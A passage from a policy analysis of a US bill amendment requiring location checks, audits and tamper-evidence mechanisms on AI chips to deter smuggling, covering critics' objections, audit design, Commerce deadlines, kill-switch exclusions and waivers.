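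Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and the conversation he describes was not recorded. But Nvidia has publicly built software that estimates a chip's location from signal delay, which fits his account. The association's objection that the requirement is untested is stronger. Offering a tool to willing customers is different from running these checks on many chips whose owners want to cheat, and nobody has published a trial of the latter.

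The June text calls only for techniques that are already feasible and accepts audits in place of location checks, so the word "infeasible" is hard to defend. The association could still reasonably object to the cost of audits, or to the burden on customers in countries with strict privacy laws. The amendment directs Commerce to find flexible arrangements for those countries.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, argues that the bill's "periodic" audits are too weak. She says inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them.

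She is right about how inspections should work, though the opportunity for cheating is slightly different here. She worries that owners will move incriminating objects off the site, whereas an owner who has sold chips to a smuggler needs to hide that chips are missing. If the owner knows the inspection dates, it can ship the chips out the day after one visit and have months before anyone notices, or borrow others to fill the racks for the next visit. Checking serial numbers would expose borrowed chips. It would not expose an owner that had diverted none and moved the same chips between two sites to make one look busy, but visiting both sites on the same day would.

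The bill does not forbid any of this. "Periodic" can include visits at unpredictable times, and Commerce could require them in its regulations. Rehman's point is therefore best read as advice to the department, which would have a year to write the rules.

### How far the Act follows the stages

The June amendment also plans for stronger protection later. If the President signed it at the end of December 2026, the deadlines would fall roughly as follows:

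| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports which mechanisms it recommends | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires the first mechanisms | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on stronger mechanisms | 2 years, then every year for 3 years | December 2028 to December 2031 |
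| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after completing an assessment | December 2030, after the first one |

The original bill set shorter deadlines than the newer text. Rehman notes that it gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms and one year to assess stronger ones. It also required Commerce to mandate the stronger mechanisms it considered appropriate ("shall"), while the newer text only allows Commerce to do so ("may").

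The later assessments would provide much of the information needed for a staged approach. Commerce has to examine methods of preventing tampering, including their cost, their effect on the chip's performance and the chance that they introduce new vulnerabilities. It also has to estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale, which is the right measure for judging whether smugglers would try. The amendment does not require anyone to attack real hardware, and without such tests the estimate would be little more than a guess.

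Commerce also has to consider whether chips with better mechanisms should be allowed into more countries. This preserves CNAS's idea of basing export licences on security, but only as a recommendation in a report, so a company deciding whether to spend four years on an enclosure would still have no commitment to rely on.

The amendment differs most clearly from CNAS on enforcement. CNAS wanted to begin with an operating licence, which can stop a chip from working. The amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Read literally, these clauses do not oblige the Secretary to require such features, but do not clearly forbid it either. An official who required an operating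 licence, or an enclosure that destroys the chip, could still expect a court challenge. Security under the Act would therefore progress from audits and location checks towards tamper evidence, but probably not as far as tamper response.

This is a reasonable place to begin for catching smugglers. It avoids giving the United States an off-switch for other countries' data centres, which was Nvidia's and China's main objection. It also means that if smugglers move 2,000 chips to China, the chips will keep working there even after a check reveals the move.

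The timetable is tight even for tamper evidence. If Commerce waited until the December 2030 deadline to first require better hardware, older chips would remain useful for frontier AI until between late 2033 and late 2034, on Petrie and Aarne's displacement figures. That is in the middle of the period when Ansari expects control over chipmaking to weaken. Under the amendment, the Secretary could waive any requirement after finding that it unduly burdens American competitiveness and conflicts with national security, and that other export powers had not dealt with a large enough supply of foreign chips without such mechanisms. The Secretary might therefore be able to waive the requirements for the stronger stages at about the time the hardware was ready. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification for any waiver.
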